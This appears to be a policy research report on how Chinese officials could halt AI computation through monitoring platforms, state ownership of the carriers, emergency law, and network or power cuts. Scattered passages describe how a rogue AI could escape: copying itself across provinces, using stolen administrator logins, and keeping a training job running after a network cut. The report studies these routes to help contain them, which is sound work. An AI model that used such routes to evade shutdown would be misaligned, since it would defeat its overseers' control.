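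Canceling a cloud subscription normally releases the customer's machines and ends whatever is running on them, so the software needed to stop some jobs remotely already exists in Sichuan. But CAICT presents cancellation as part of ordinary sales and doesn't mention any right for the platform to cancel a subscription against the customer's wishes. A cancellation order would also pass through China Mobile's software, and China Mobile could presumably withdraw the platform's access.

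The pilot connected just over 0.54 EFLOPS of China Mobile's computing in Sichuan, equal to about half a percent of the carrier's national total in June 2026. Deep access covers only the public cloud. More than ten customers had placed orders through the special section of the marketplace.

Xiamen's reporting system has no command for stopping anything. Each center sends data to the platform, which replies only with a status code, a short message and a reference number. The platform issues each center an identity and secret keys for signing and encrypting its reports, but these don't let the platform log in to the center's servers. Xiamen could build a separate channel for canceling jobs, but the centers would have to install software that accepted the commands.

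The Guangxi draft also would not give its platforms control over data centers. They would send alerts by text message or email and suggest ways to balance loads or save power, including switching equipment on or off. Someone else would have to carry out the suggestions. The draft has several levels of administrator, but their permissions apply to the monitoring platform, not the data centers.

MIIT's 2025 plan calls for common rules on how computing resources connect, accept jobs, run and exit. An exit rule could let a platform remove a supplier that broke its terms, but the supplier's machines would stay on, as they would after disconnection from Xirang.

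The plan also calls for emergency planning and drills to keep services running, and it recommends backup systems that take over when one site fails. These backups protect against fires and broken cables, but they could hinder a shutdown, because software might treat a deliberate stop as a fault and move the work to another site. A stop order would have to reach whoever manages the backups as well as the operator of the first site.

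The plan for building MIIT's regional and industry nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes something closer to a control system. Each node would have six core systems. One would gather real-time information from suppliers, platforms and applications to monitor whether computing is running safely. Another would handle security controls, vulnerability scans and risk assessments. The security controls might include blocking a user, but they seem mainly intended to protect the node from attack.

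Better scheduling software could make it easier to stop applications remotely, because software that can start an application at several sites can usually be made to stop it at all of them. MIIT's 2025 task list for computing research, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, invited teams to develop a system for scheduling jobs across regions and different kinds of chips. Another project aimed to install applications at several sites automatically by 2026.

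The login problem would remain where networks have different owners. *Computing power network* (2025), a standard from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes how to identify and arrange resources within one computing network, but leaves out authentication and job placement across several networks. China could write its own rules for this. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025) reports that a draft MIIT guide called for more than 50 new or revised computing standards by 2027, including some on interconnection, platforms and security. But a common standard would only make cancellation commands readable across systems, and each owner would still have to authorize the platform to send them.

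### A control panel or a marketplace?

Official plans offer some evidence that the platforms could become a means of central control. China's new five-year plan calls for stronger national monitoring and scheduling, and MIIT's 2025 action plan treats interconnection partly as a way to modernize regulation. CAICT reports that Shanghai officials are using strict supervision of operational safety to bring computing centers into the system, and that they want scheduling businesses to register with the authorities. Such supervision could give officials a reason to demand more access over time.

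The platforms are also becoming more capable. A few years ago MIIT depended on forms that companies filled in, but it wants automatic data from every province by the end of 2026. Sichuan began by monitoring machines and can now open and cancel some of them. If other provinces copied Sichuan's deep access and applied it to large AI clusters, a platform could eventually stop a substantial amount of computing.

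For now, though, most of the platforms work more like marketplaces, in keeping with the NDRC's emphasis on market forces. In June 2026, Shanghai's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited suppliers to apply to join the city's two platforms. Those that joined had to connect their computing, report its type and scale, and provide stable service, normally for at least a year. In return, the city offered introductions to customers and possible subsidies.

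Suppliers need to trust a marketplace like this. If Shanghai could stop any connected machine without warning, a company that sold guaranteed computing time might stay out or connect only its spare capacity. The city could make connection compulsory, but it would have to enforce the rule against companies that currently join to find customers.

CAICT compares the Chinese platforms with Nvidia's DGX Cloud Lepton, a commercial service that matches developers with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in other companies' data centers. Those companies still run their own machines. Unlike Lepton, many of the Chinese platforms have government backing, which may make suppliers more willing to comply with an informal request.

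The reported figures are consistent with a marketplace that has extensive monitoring. Peng Cheng Lab can see about 1,370 EFLOPS. MIIT's national service platform has assigned identity codes to over 100 EFLOPS, about 5% of the national total in March. The Sichuan pilot, where a platform can cancel some of another company's cloud services, involves about half an EFLOPS. The 72% coverage figure clearly measures how much the state can see. None of these figures gives a full count of what officials could stop, because the systems overlap and other platforms may have similar powers.

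For officials to control computing centers through the monitoring platform, the centers would have to accept cancellations that neither the owner nor the customer had requested. Officials would also have to guard that power closely, because an intruder who stole the platform's credentials could shut down hospitals, factories and AI companies across the country. The government might reasonably decide that it was safer to leave the controls with each operator and use the platforms to identify which operator to call.

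## Who may order a stop, and what ownership adds

Beijing has the authority to instruct the managers of companies it owns. As a regulator, it can also give orders to any company that runs a network or sells computing, whoever owns it. The carriers answer to the state as both owner and regulator, while Huawei and ByteDance answer only to regulators. A city-owned computing center also has a state owner, but that owner is the city rather than the central government.

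### The owner's route to a carrier

The state's control as owner begins with the Communist Party's central leadership, which chooses the people who run the carriers. The three parent groups are among about 50 state enterprises whose heads rank as vice-ministers. The Party's Central Organization Department manages those top posts, and SASAC has more say over the deputies.

SASAC's formal powers are those of a shareholder. Under the 2008 Law on State-Owned Assets of Enterprises, it appoints or nominates senior managers, reviews their performance every year and at the end of each term, and rewards or penalizes them accordingly. The same law forbids it to interfere in a company's operations except as an owner. Canceling one customer's training run is an operating decision, so ordering it directly would stretch SASAC's powers.

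The Party has more freedom to order a stop. Each carrier has a Party committee of senior managers, which discusses major decisions before the board takes them, and the board's chairman normally leads the committee too. An instruction from the Party leadership could therefore become company policy after one meeting, or after one phone call in an emergency.

Carrier executives have good reason to take such a call seriously. In 2004 Beijing moved senior executives among the three competing carriers. In 2015 the heads of China Telecom and China Unicom swapped jobs. Four months later Party investigators opened a case against one of them, Chang Xiaobing, and a court later sentenced him to six years in prison for bribery.

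The carriers have also followed political instructions that cost them money. In March 2018 the premier told the national legislature that domestic roaming charges for mobile data would end, and all three carriers dropped them on 1 July. This is good evidence that the central government can change what a carrier does in every province at once. The change took almost four months, though the carriers had no reason to hurry.

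Headquarters would pass the order to the cloud subsidiary, the provincial company or both. It appoints the provincial managers and sets their budgets. The carriers' network operations centers work around the clock, so they could receive an order at night. SASAC has no similar center for AI clusters. It oversees about a hundred groups, including oil companies, steelmakers and airlines, and would probably leave the technical details to MIIT or the carrier.

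### Why SASAC can't instruct a city's company

China's central and local governments own their companies separately. Provinces, cities and many districts have their own state-assets offices. SASAC guides and supervises these offices' work, but it isn't a shareholder in their companies and can't appoint their managers.

Shenzhen's Longgang district, for example, controls the company that sought a contractor for the AI cluster in Gui'an. If Beijing used ownership to stop that cluster, the order would pass through Guangdong province, Shenzhen, Longgang and the local state company before reaching the contractor's engineers in Guizhou. SASAC would have no formal part in this.

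The Party hierarchy makes the chain of command stronger than it looks. The central leadership appoints provincial Party secretaries and governors, who influence the careers of the officials below them. Beijing relied heavily on this chain in its 2021 campaign against cryptocurrency mining. But each level has to understand the order and pass it on, and has some room to interpret it. A vague instruction to "strengthen management" of AI computing could lead to a shutdown in one city and only inspections in another.

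### The regulator's route

Regulators can deal directly with the operator. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law puts the CAC in charge of overall coordination and makes the telecom ministry, the police and other agencies responsible for their own fields, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The table shows how the three main regulators reach a data center.

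| Regulator | Local arm | Main hold over an operator |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Communications administration in each province, which answers to MIIT | Telecom licenses |
| CAC | Provincial and city internet offices, which are part of local Party and government | Registration of AI services, cybersecurity supervision |
| Ministry of Public Security | Local police cyber units | Inspections, investigations and detention |

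MIIT has the most direct authority over the carriers' network business and commercial data centers. A company that rents out data halls or sells cloud computing to the public needs a telecom license, whether its owner is SASAC, a city or a private investor. MIIT or the provincial administration can suspend or revoke the license for serious violations. A company that trains models only on its own servers doesn't need this type of license, so MIIT has less leverage over it.

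The Cybersecurity Law partly fills this gap because it covers anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China. Network operators must put someone in charge of security, keep logs for at least six months and have an emergency plan. Under Article 30, they must also give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. These duties would help officials find a dangerous job and the people who could stop it.

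The police already use their powers on AI companies. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security organized nationwide inspections of registered AI models and services, according to National Business Daily. Inspectors found that most companies focused on preventing their models from producing unacceptable content and had little verifiable control over how data and outputs were used. Some had bought security equipment and left it unused. The ministry warned that a company's written rules could count against it if it couldn't prove that anyone had followed them.

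Private companies have obeyed regulators quickly. In July 2021, the CAC barred the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users two days after its New York stock listing, and had app stores remove its app two days later. In June 2025, several AI chatbots, including Alibaba's and Tencent's, stopped analyzing photos of exam questions during the hours of the national college entrance exams.

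Both cases show that officials can get a company to restrict a service within days, or at a set hour, without owning the company. Neither case involved switching off a data center. Didi's existing users could still order cars, and the chatbots kept answering other questions.

### What each law allows

No Chinese law explicitly gives officials the power to halt AI computation, so they would have to use general laws on network security, emergencies, telecoms or defense. The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its latest amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The revised Emergency Response Law took effect in November 2024, and the rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect a year later.

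| Law or rules | Who decides | What they can order | Does it cover computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | The State Council (China's cabinet) decides or approves | Temporary limits on network communications in specified regions | Names only communication |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 58 | Regulators, at provincial level or above for Article 58 | Technical and other measures to remove a danger | Possibly, but doesn't name it |
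| Emergency Response Law, Article 73 | The government leading the response | Limits on the use of equipment, and suspension of business that could spread harm | Yes, after an accident |
| Emergency Response Law, Article 74 | The government handling the incident | Control of buildings, equipment and power supply in an area | Yes, after a public-order incident |
| Telecommunications Regulations | MIIT, with State Council approval | Use of any telecom facilities to keep important communications working | No, only communication |
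| National Defense Mobilization Law | The State Council and Central Military Commission, after a decision to mobilize | Controls on telecoms, information networks and energy supply, among other industries | Probably, but only during mobilization |
| Incident-reporting rules of 2025 | The CAC and police receive the reports | Reports about the incident | No |

Article 60, the best-known shutdown power in the Cybersecurity Law, applies when limits on communications are necessary to protect national security and public order, or to deal with a major public-order incident. It covers measures "such as" restrictions on communications, so a lawyer could argue that it allows others. But restricting communications is the only example given, and cutting a data center's outside connection wouldn't necessarily stop a training run. The government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang in 2009, long before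 this law existed.

Articles 57 and 58 would suit a targeted order better. Under Article 57, when a cybersecurity incident occurs, authorities must require the operator to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. Ending a job or powering off servers could easily count as one. Under Article 58, officials at provincial level or above can summon the head of a company whose network has a serious security risk, and the company must fix the problem as they require.

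The Emergency Response Law comes closest to an explicit power to stop machines. Article 73 lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. It applies to natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. The National Overall Emergency Response Plan (2025) classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, so Article 73 would probably cover an AI system that broke into other companies' networks.

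If officials instead treated the event as a public-order incident, a category that includes crime and terrorism, they could use Article 74 to control the power supply, buildings and equipment in a particular area. A stop order under either article would bind both private and state-owned companies.

Article 10 would limit how officials used these powers. Emergency measures must be proportionate, and when several are available, officials should choose the one that least harms the rights of people and companies. Officials might therefore have a legal reason to try canceling a job through software first, even if they thought cutting power at the breakers was more reliable.

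The emergency provision in the Telecommunications Regulations lets MIIT take over telecom facilities after a major disaster to keep important calls and messages getting through, rather than to shut services down. MIIT's licensing powers under the same regulations are more useful for ordering a stop, but suspending a license is a penalty for breaking the rules, so it is not a quick way to end one customer's computing job.

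The National Defense Mobilization Law, as passed in 2010, grants much wider powers but sets a much higher threshold for using them. The standing committee of the national legislature must first decide to mobilize in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The State Council and the Central Military Commission can then impose controls on whole industries, and governments can requisition civilian property. A government that believed an AI system threatened national survival might use this law, but it would be an odd choice for stopping a single training run.

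The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also let authorities order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but they don't apply to a company that is developing a model and hasn't yet offered it to anyone.

### A dangerous model that hasn't done any harm

The law gives officials the least power to order a stop before an accident has happened. Suppose a startup is training a model in a rented cluster, and outside researchers warn that the model could soon help design weapons or escape its developers' control. If the servers are working normally and there has been no security breach, an official who wanted to stop the training run would have trouble finding a legal article that authorizes it.

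Under the incident-reporting rules, a cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the country, society or economy, according to the CAC's published answers to reporters. Causes can include software defects as well as attacks, so an AI system that damaged other computers by mistake would qualify. A training run that seemed likely to produce a dangerous model would not qualify, at least until harm occurred.

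The Emergency Response Law's definition is broader and includes sudden events that could cause serious social harm. An AI system that had started copying itself to other machines would fit, even if it had done no damage. A training run going as planned would be harder to describe as sudden.

After a high-level alert, local governments can also close places exposed to the danger and restrict activities that might spread it. The national plan lists suspending business and production among the possible measures. These measures must be based on a law, and the alert system was designed for dangers with familiar warning signs, such as storms and epidemics.

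Experts haven't settled what would count as losing control of an AI system either. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It describes two possible meanings: the system no longer follows the rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it. If a model disobeyed its developers but they could still delete it, it would meet only the first description.

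An official could probably find another reason to close a data center, such as fire safety, energy use or a license problem. That might work against a small private company with one site, but it would work less well against a large cloud company with clusters in many provinces, because the official would need a different excuse for each building.

### Which government would take charge

China's emergency system is mainly territorial. The county government where an incident happens must act first and report to the next level up. Under the national plan, provinces in principle command the response to the two most serious classes of incident, while cities and counties handle the rest. When an incident crosses a provincial border, the provinces can respond together or the central government can take over.

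These rules are sensible for a flood or a chemical leak, but an AI incident may not have a clear location. An incident in Longgang's cluster would involve officials in both Guizhou and Guangdong, and if the AI system had copied itself to a third province, that province's government would be involved too.

Carriers add another complication because their local companies belong to a central enterprise. The national plan provides for this type of problem, since one job of a national emergency command is to coordinate between central organizations at the scene and the local Party and government.

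The national plan assigns coordination of cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents to the office of the central internet commission, which shares its staff and leaders with the CAC. The police coordinate major public-order incidents, and the Ministry of Emergency Management coordinates industrial accidents. An incident in which an AI system stole money and damaged a factory could fall under all three. The State Council can set up a single command for such cases. Under Article 20 of the Emergency Response Law, that command's orders have the same force as those of the government that created it.

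How soon an incident must be reported to Beijing depends partly on whose system it affects. The table gives the reporting times for the more serious classes of incident, from *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's translation of the 2025 rules.

| System affected | Operator's first report | Next report, for the most serious cases |
|---|---|---|
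| Critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the responsible agency and police | Within another half hour, to the national authorities |
| Networks of central government bodies and their affiliates | Within 2 hours, to the body's own internet office | Within another hour, to the CAC |
| Other networks | Within 4 hours, to the provincial internet office | Within another hour, to the CAC |

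Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public. The listed sectors include public telecoms, so parts of a carrier's network probably qualify, but a new AI cluster might not. News of an incident at an ordinary city-owned center could therefore take up to five hours to reach Beijing and still meet the reporting deadlines, which run only from when the operator notices the problem.

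The rules require operators to write the same duty to report into contracts with outside security and maintenance firms. This is useful for centers like the one in Gui'an, where the contractor's engineers may notice something wrong before the owner does. But the rules cover only reporting, and don't let the contractor stop a suspicious job without first getting permission.

The national plan favors speed over procedure for extreme events that are unlikely, dangerous and out of the ordinary, and directs officials to raise the response level decisively. A loss of control over AI would clearly be such an event, but someone would have to recognize it in time.

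### What official plans say about losing control of AI

Chinese officials now discuss loss of control openly. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, listed extreme loss-of-control risks among five main dangers from AI (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Two weeks later China Daily reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly (*Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had prepared for some of the dangers that researchers at the US company Anthropic warn about (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

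The published emergency plan mentions AI safety only once, in a long list of things that officials should monitor. It has no separate category for AI incidents, no threshold for declaring one and no procedure for stopping a model. The plan leaves detailed measures to specialized plans, so a future plan for AI could add these.

The clearest official reference to an emergency stop is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency center released it under the CAC's guidance. The framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It also calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

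These ideas sound much like the automatic circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher proposes for fast accidents. The framework is not binding and does not specify who would trigger a stop. A developer could build a one-click control that stopped its own model, but a carrier could build one that stopped every job in a cluster, which would need much better protection against misuse.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the framework's new principle on preventing loss of control a "major leap" in governance, according to China Daily (2025). Sheehan and Singer, however, think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that control of political content will remain the main purpose of its binding rules. But they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

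The committee released version 3.0 in September 2026. It keeps the same basic structure and updates the risk categories and countermeasures, Xinhua reported. Binding rules may come from two other projects. In July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up work on an AI law, and the national standards agency approved a plan for a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported both.

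The agent standard could matter sooner than the AI law. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards. If the final agent standard required a reliable stop function, companies would have to build one into their agents whether or not the AI law had passed. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government's rules for agents aim to keep decisions about an agent's actions with its user. A user's stop button would help with ordinary mistakes, but it wouldn't let a ministry stop the agent against the user's wishes.

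### Whether anyone has practiced

Chinese law requires many cybersecurity drills. Operators of critical infrastructure must practice their emergency plans regularly, and the CAC must organize drills for them. The national emergency plan also requires the bodies that write emergency plans to rehearse them, and allows penalties for those that don't. Since 2016 the police have run large annual exercises in which teams of hackers attack the real systems of government bodies and major companies, including carriers.

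Most of this practice is about keeping services running or restoring them. Liaoning province's communications emergency plan (2024), for instance, provides for a command headquarters, city-level commands and several levels of response, all to protect communications. A carrier's staff may therefore have years of experience restoring failed data centers without ever having deliberately shut down a working one.

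Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the national plan requires anyone to rehearse an AI shutdown, and no such drill by the carriers, MIIT or the CAC in 2025 or 2026 is widely known. They may have held one in private, particularly since state security officials are now involved in AI policy. If they haven't, the phone numbers they would use to pass on a stop order would go untested until the first real one.

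MIIT could run a useful drill without interrupting any customers. It could start a harmless test job in several carriers' clusters and give each headquarters only the customer's name. The carriers would then have to find the job, stop it, lock its saved files and prevent the backup system from restarting it. Repeating the drill at 3 a.m. in a city-owned center would show how much of the delay came from technology and how much from finding someone willing to make the decision.

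### Does ownership add anything to regulation?

Suppose the same dangerous job is running in two clusters in Hohhot, one owned by China Telecom and the other by ByteDance's Volcano Engine. If the job had already damaged other systems, the CAC or the local government could order both companies to stop it without prior court approval. Both would probably comply, and how quickly each did so would most likely depend on how easily its staff could find the job.

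Ownership makes more difference when the legal grounds are weak. The Party leadership could tell China Telecom to stop a job that had done no harm, and the company's managers wouldn't ask for the legal basis. The customer might sue China Telecom for breach of contract, but the company would have little reason to challenge its owner. ByteDance would probably agree to an informal request too, because it depends on regulators for licenses and approvals, though it might first ask how long the stop would last and whether its competitors had received the same request.

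A regulator that imposed a suspension as a formal penalty would also have to follow China's Administrative Penalty Law, which allows a company facing an order to suspend business or the loss of its license to ask for a hearing. Emergency powers avoid most of the delay this procedure causes, but only if officials can show there is an emergency.

State managers also face an extra penalty under the Emergency Response Law. Article 98 sets administrative penalties for anyone who disobeys a lawful emergency order and causes serious consequences, plus disciplinary action if the person directly responsible is a public official. China's supervision law treats managers of state-owned enterprises as public officials, so a China Telecom manager could lose their career over a refusal that might bring only a fine at a private company.

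This personal risk probably matters more to a carrier than the fines. Article 96 sets a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000) for companies that fail to prevent or respond to a serious incident. China Mobile's AI computing services earn that in less than an hour, judging by their revenue in the first half of 2026. The article also lets officials order the company to stop business or revoke its permits, which would harm the company far more than the fine.

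The strongest argument that ownership matters is that Beijing could tell the carriers to prepare for a stop without passing a law. It could have them build emergency stop procedures into every AI cluster, keep separate passwords for the management controllers and staff a national control desk. SASAC could make this part of executives' performance reviews. Doing the same for private clouds would need a regulation or standard, and the companies would argue about the cost. There is little sign that Beijing has used its ownership in this way. The carriers' announcements are mostly about building more capacity and keeping it in use.

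Those goals also discourage a quick stop. SASAC judges central enterprises on profit, return on equity, productivity and research spending, among other things, and wants them to expand in AI. A provincial manager who interrupted a big customer's service because of a false alarm would lose revenue and might lose the customer. The manager might wait for written confirmation unless headquarters had promised in advance that nobody would be punished for an honest mistake. Local state companies have even more reason to wait, since many still have to pay for their chips.

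Political rank can make a carrier harder for local officials to command. A carrier's chairman ranks with a vice-minister, well above the head of a provincial communications administration. The administration has legal authority over the carrier's license, but if its instructions conflicted with those from headquarters, the carrier's provincial manager would have a hard choice. A private data-center company has no such rank and would find the same official harder to ignore.

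The number of ministries involved complicates both routes. MIIT, the CAC, the police, state security and the NDRC all have a role in AI policy, and SASAC is a sixth body when the operator is a carrier. They could disagree about whether a warning was serious or who should sign the order. The Party leadership can settle such disputes, but only after someone alerts it to the problem. In a fast-moving incident, a prior agreement on who decides in the first hour would help more than another chain of command.

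State ownership also covers only some of the machines. The carriers own between 7% and 10% of China's AI computing, and an order from SASAC wouldn't change who holds the passwords in the halls they rent to others. For those servers and everything private companies own, the state must rely on regulators. City-owned centers are a partial exception because their mayors can act as owners, but Beijing can use that power only through the local governments.

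Ownership matters more for a halt that lasts months or years. The Emergency Response Law requires officials to lift their measures once they have controlled or removed the threat. They can requisition servers for an emergency, but must return them afterward and pay fair compensation. An owner has no such time limit, so Beijing could keep a carrier's AI cluster off for a year by changing the company's plans and accepting lower profits. To do the same at a private company, it would probably need a new law, a continuing threat that it could defend as an emergency, or enough money to persuade the owner.

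## Cutting the network or the power from outside

Officials with a valid stop order may be unable to find anyone who can log in to the servers, or may not trust the person who answers. They could still have a carrier disconnect the data center from outside networks or a grid company cut off its electricity, neither of which requires the server operator. State-owned companies control both the network connections and the power supply, so the state can also reach many machines it doesn't own. But the chips keep running after a network cut, and a well-equipped site can run on its own generators for a day or two after a grid cut.

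### From one port to a whole region

The narrowest cut a carrier can make is to close a port, the socket on its equipment that serves one line. A large site usually has several lines, so closing one port may not disconnect it.

A carrier can also withdraw routes. Each network uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce the blocks of internet addresses it can reach. When a carrier withdraws its announcement for a block, other networks lose that path. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) calculates that most of the internet would become unreachable if all the largest networks withdrew their announcements at once. But a large cloud company can announce its addresses through several carriers, so if only one carrier acted, traffic would move to the remaining paths within minutes. A block may also serve thousands of customers,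 most of whom have nothing to do with the dangerous job.

The carriers isolate a region by closing the links between its local networks and the national backbone. Computers inside the region can still reach one another. The state's filtering equipment at the national border can block traffic without disconnecting any cables.

Carriers could instead stop translating a service's name into its numeric address. This would cut off most people who use a chatbot, but software can connect directly to the numeric address. Vermeer expects that even if the internet's central name servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many lookups working for about a day.

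Large customers design their connections to be hard to break. Kingsoft Cloud's terms for the data halls it rents require the landlord to admit several carriers and let them bring in dark fiber, which is bare fiber that the customer lights with its own equipment. The two main network routes into the hall must be physically separate. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom might all have to act to disconnect such a hall. A dark fiber link may have no carrier port to close, so someone would have to unplug or cut the fiber itself.

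The landlord could be more useful than any one carrier for cutting the network. Under the same terms, the carriers bring their lines to the campus entrance and the landlord provides the cable routes from there to the halls, so its technicians could disconnect every carrier at one or two places. They would need an accurate cable plan, and they would also cut off any neighboring halls that shared those routes.

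Some new links may run outside the carriers' own cable routes. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) calls for a high-speed connection to Xinjiang with two separate routes, and proposes exploring the use of fiber along highways and power lines. Officials isolating a site on that connection might have to contact a highway operator or grid company as well as the carriers.

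### What a network cut leaves running

If the outside network connection were cut, a training job with its data already on site would keep running, because the chips in a hall exchange data over its internal network. The job could continue for days or weeks, until it finished or hit a fault that needed an engineer.

A network cut has more effect on work that depends on outside connections. It would stop a chatbot from answering users, interrupt a training run split between two cities, and keep an AI system from copying itself to other sites. The cut wouldn't undo anything the system had already sent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that other people and systems may have acted on an AI system's output before anyone switches it off.

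Cutting the network too early could also make the job harder to stop, because administrators in other cities would lose their access. A carrier should therefore give them a chance to cancel the job first, or keep one closely watched line open for them. An AI system that had stolen an administrator's password might use the same line, so officials would have to decide which risk was greater.

Investigators may want the connection open for a while too. Barnett and colleagues suggest using internet addresses to find the hardware running a rogue AI system. If a carrier disconnected the first known copy immediately, investigators might lose the traffic that would have led them to others.

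### Ten months without the internet in Xinjiang

China has already cut a whole region off from the internet. On 5 July 2009, deadly violence broke out in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, after security forces suppressed a Uyghur demonstration. Most internet providers stopped service around midnight. The blackout covered a region with more than 20 million people and about a sixth of China's land, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in a Virtual Cage*.

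According to a resident's account summarized in Global Voices' *China* (2010), China Telecom's network went down first, followed by those of China Mobile, China Unicom and the universities. A separate scientific network lasted until 9 July, and a basic form of mobile browsing until mid-August. The authorities also stopped text messages and, from August, international calls, except those made from booths at the telecom company's building.

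On 7 July 2009 the Party secretary of Urumqi announced that authorities had cut internet access in the city to "quench the riot quickly", according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (2010). The cut lasted 312 days. A notice reproduced in Global Voices' *China reconnects Xinjiang* (2010) records that the regional Party committee and government decided to restore full service from 14 May 2010.

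The authorities left some connections open on purpose. Finance and transport companies kept their internal networks, and the police and communications departments kept internet access. Residents could open websites on servers inside Xinjiang and some government sites elsewhere. Some people got around the shutdown by using satellite links or dialing up providers in other provinces over phone lines. The authorities blocked those phone numbers soon after discovering them, but residents kept finding new ones.

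By January 2010, dozens of people were leaving the region every weekend on a 13-hour train ride to use the internet café in the town of Liuyuan, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *What Internet?* (2010).

Service returned in stages, starting with two state news sites on 28 December and limited access to two commercial portals on 10 January. Online banking, securities trading and student enrollment resumed later that month. The Uyghur Human Rights Project estimates that more than 80% of Uyghur websites never returned. It also argues that the blackout helped the state hide mass arrests and disappearances.

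The Xinjiang case is strong evidence that the authorities can get competing carriers to isolate a region within days, exempt selected users and maintain the cut for months. Servers in Xinjiang kept running and serving local users, however, so the case does not show that the authorities could stop computing this way. The exemptions also meant that a resident with a contact at a connected business could use its network, and an AI system with a stolen login might do the same.

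A similar cut today would affect more computing. Companies in Chongqing now send model training jobs to Xinjiang, and they would lose contact with those jobs while the jobs kept running. City-level cuts would be less disruptive. In June 2009, the internet went down for a few days in Shishou, a city in Hubei, after riots. Global Voices notes that news of the unrest still got out because a major highway connected Shishou to other cities.

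### Seventy-four minutes in August 2025

A much shorter disruption affected China's connections with the rest of the world on 20 August 2025. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Mingshi Wu, 2025) reports that the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering cross-border traffic, broke connections on port 443 from about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time. Port numbers identify types of traffic, and 443 is the standard one for encrypted web connections.

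Wu tested the block from a rented server in Beijing and from several places abroad. Two computers open a connection by exchanging a request and a reply. For connections begun in China, the firewall responded to either message by sending the computer in Beijing three forged instructions to drop the connection. For connections begun abroad, only the Chinese server's reply triggered the forged instructions. Wu tested only new connections, so transfers already under way may have survived.

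The block prevented people in China from reaching most foreign websites. It also interrupted services that Apple and Tesla run through servers abroad, according to CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet*.

Other common ports stayed open, including port 22, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. An engineer abroad, or an AI system with the right password, could still have controlled a server in China during the block. The block also didn't cover traffic within China, so an AI system could have copied itself from Hohhot to Shenzhen.

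Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the block was deliberate. The forged messages didn't match those of any known firewall device, and Wu thinks the cause was either a new device or a known one in a new or faulty configuration. The event shows that the border equipment can block a major type of traffic nationwide and unblock it soon afterward. It is weak evidence of an emergency plan, because a technician's mistake would have looked the same from outside.

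### From the grid to the server

Two central state-owned companies, State Grid and Southern Grid, deliver most of China's electricity, but western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, owned by the regional government. An order to cut power to Huawei's Horinger campus would therefore go to that regional company, while an order for a site in Guizhou would go to Southern Grid.

High-voltage lines carry electricity to a substation, which lowers the voltage for the site. Some carriers plan to build their own substations. China Unicom's Chongqing branch applied to build a 110-kilovolt substation inside its data-center campus, according to a notice from the environmental bureau of Chongqing's Liangjiang New Area (2025). China Mobile's Jiangsu company is planning one for its data center in Wuxi, according to an environmental report by Jiangsu Tongkai Ecological Technology (2025).

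A data center with a private substation is easier to cut off on its own, because the grid company can open the switches on the lines that feed the substation without affecting the neighbors. If a smaller data center shares a line with shops and apartments, cutting that line would cut their power too.

Inside the site, electricity passes through transformers and batteries before it reaches the servers. After a grid cut, the batteries carry the load until the generators start, normally within about a minute. Data centers typically also have transfer switches, which switch the supply from the grid to the generators, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center*.

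A grid cut therefore works quickly only if someone also disables the backup supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines unplugging a data center as disconnecting both its primary and its backup supply. It suggests that inspectors could check the disconnection using the site's power draw, its known generating equipment and possibly thermal images. In practice, the grid company would need help from the facility operator's electricians, or police would have to bring their own.

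### How long a 30-megawatt site could last

The table estimates how long backup power would last at full load for a site that draws 30 megawatts, including cooling. The fuel figure is typical for large diesel generators. The 12-hour reserve comes from China's national design code for top-grade data centers, which allows less where fuel deliveries are reliable. The 48-hour reserve comes from *现场电力恢复能力*, the rules for suppliers to the British bank Barclays, which accept a resupply contract instead.

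| Item | Assumption | Result for a 30-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 15 minutes at full load | 15 minutes |
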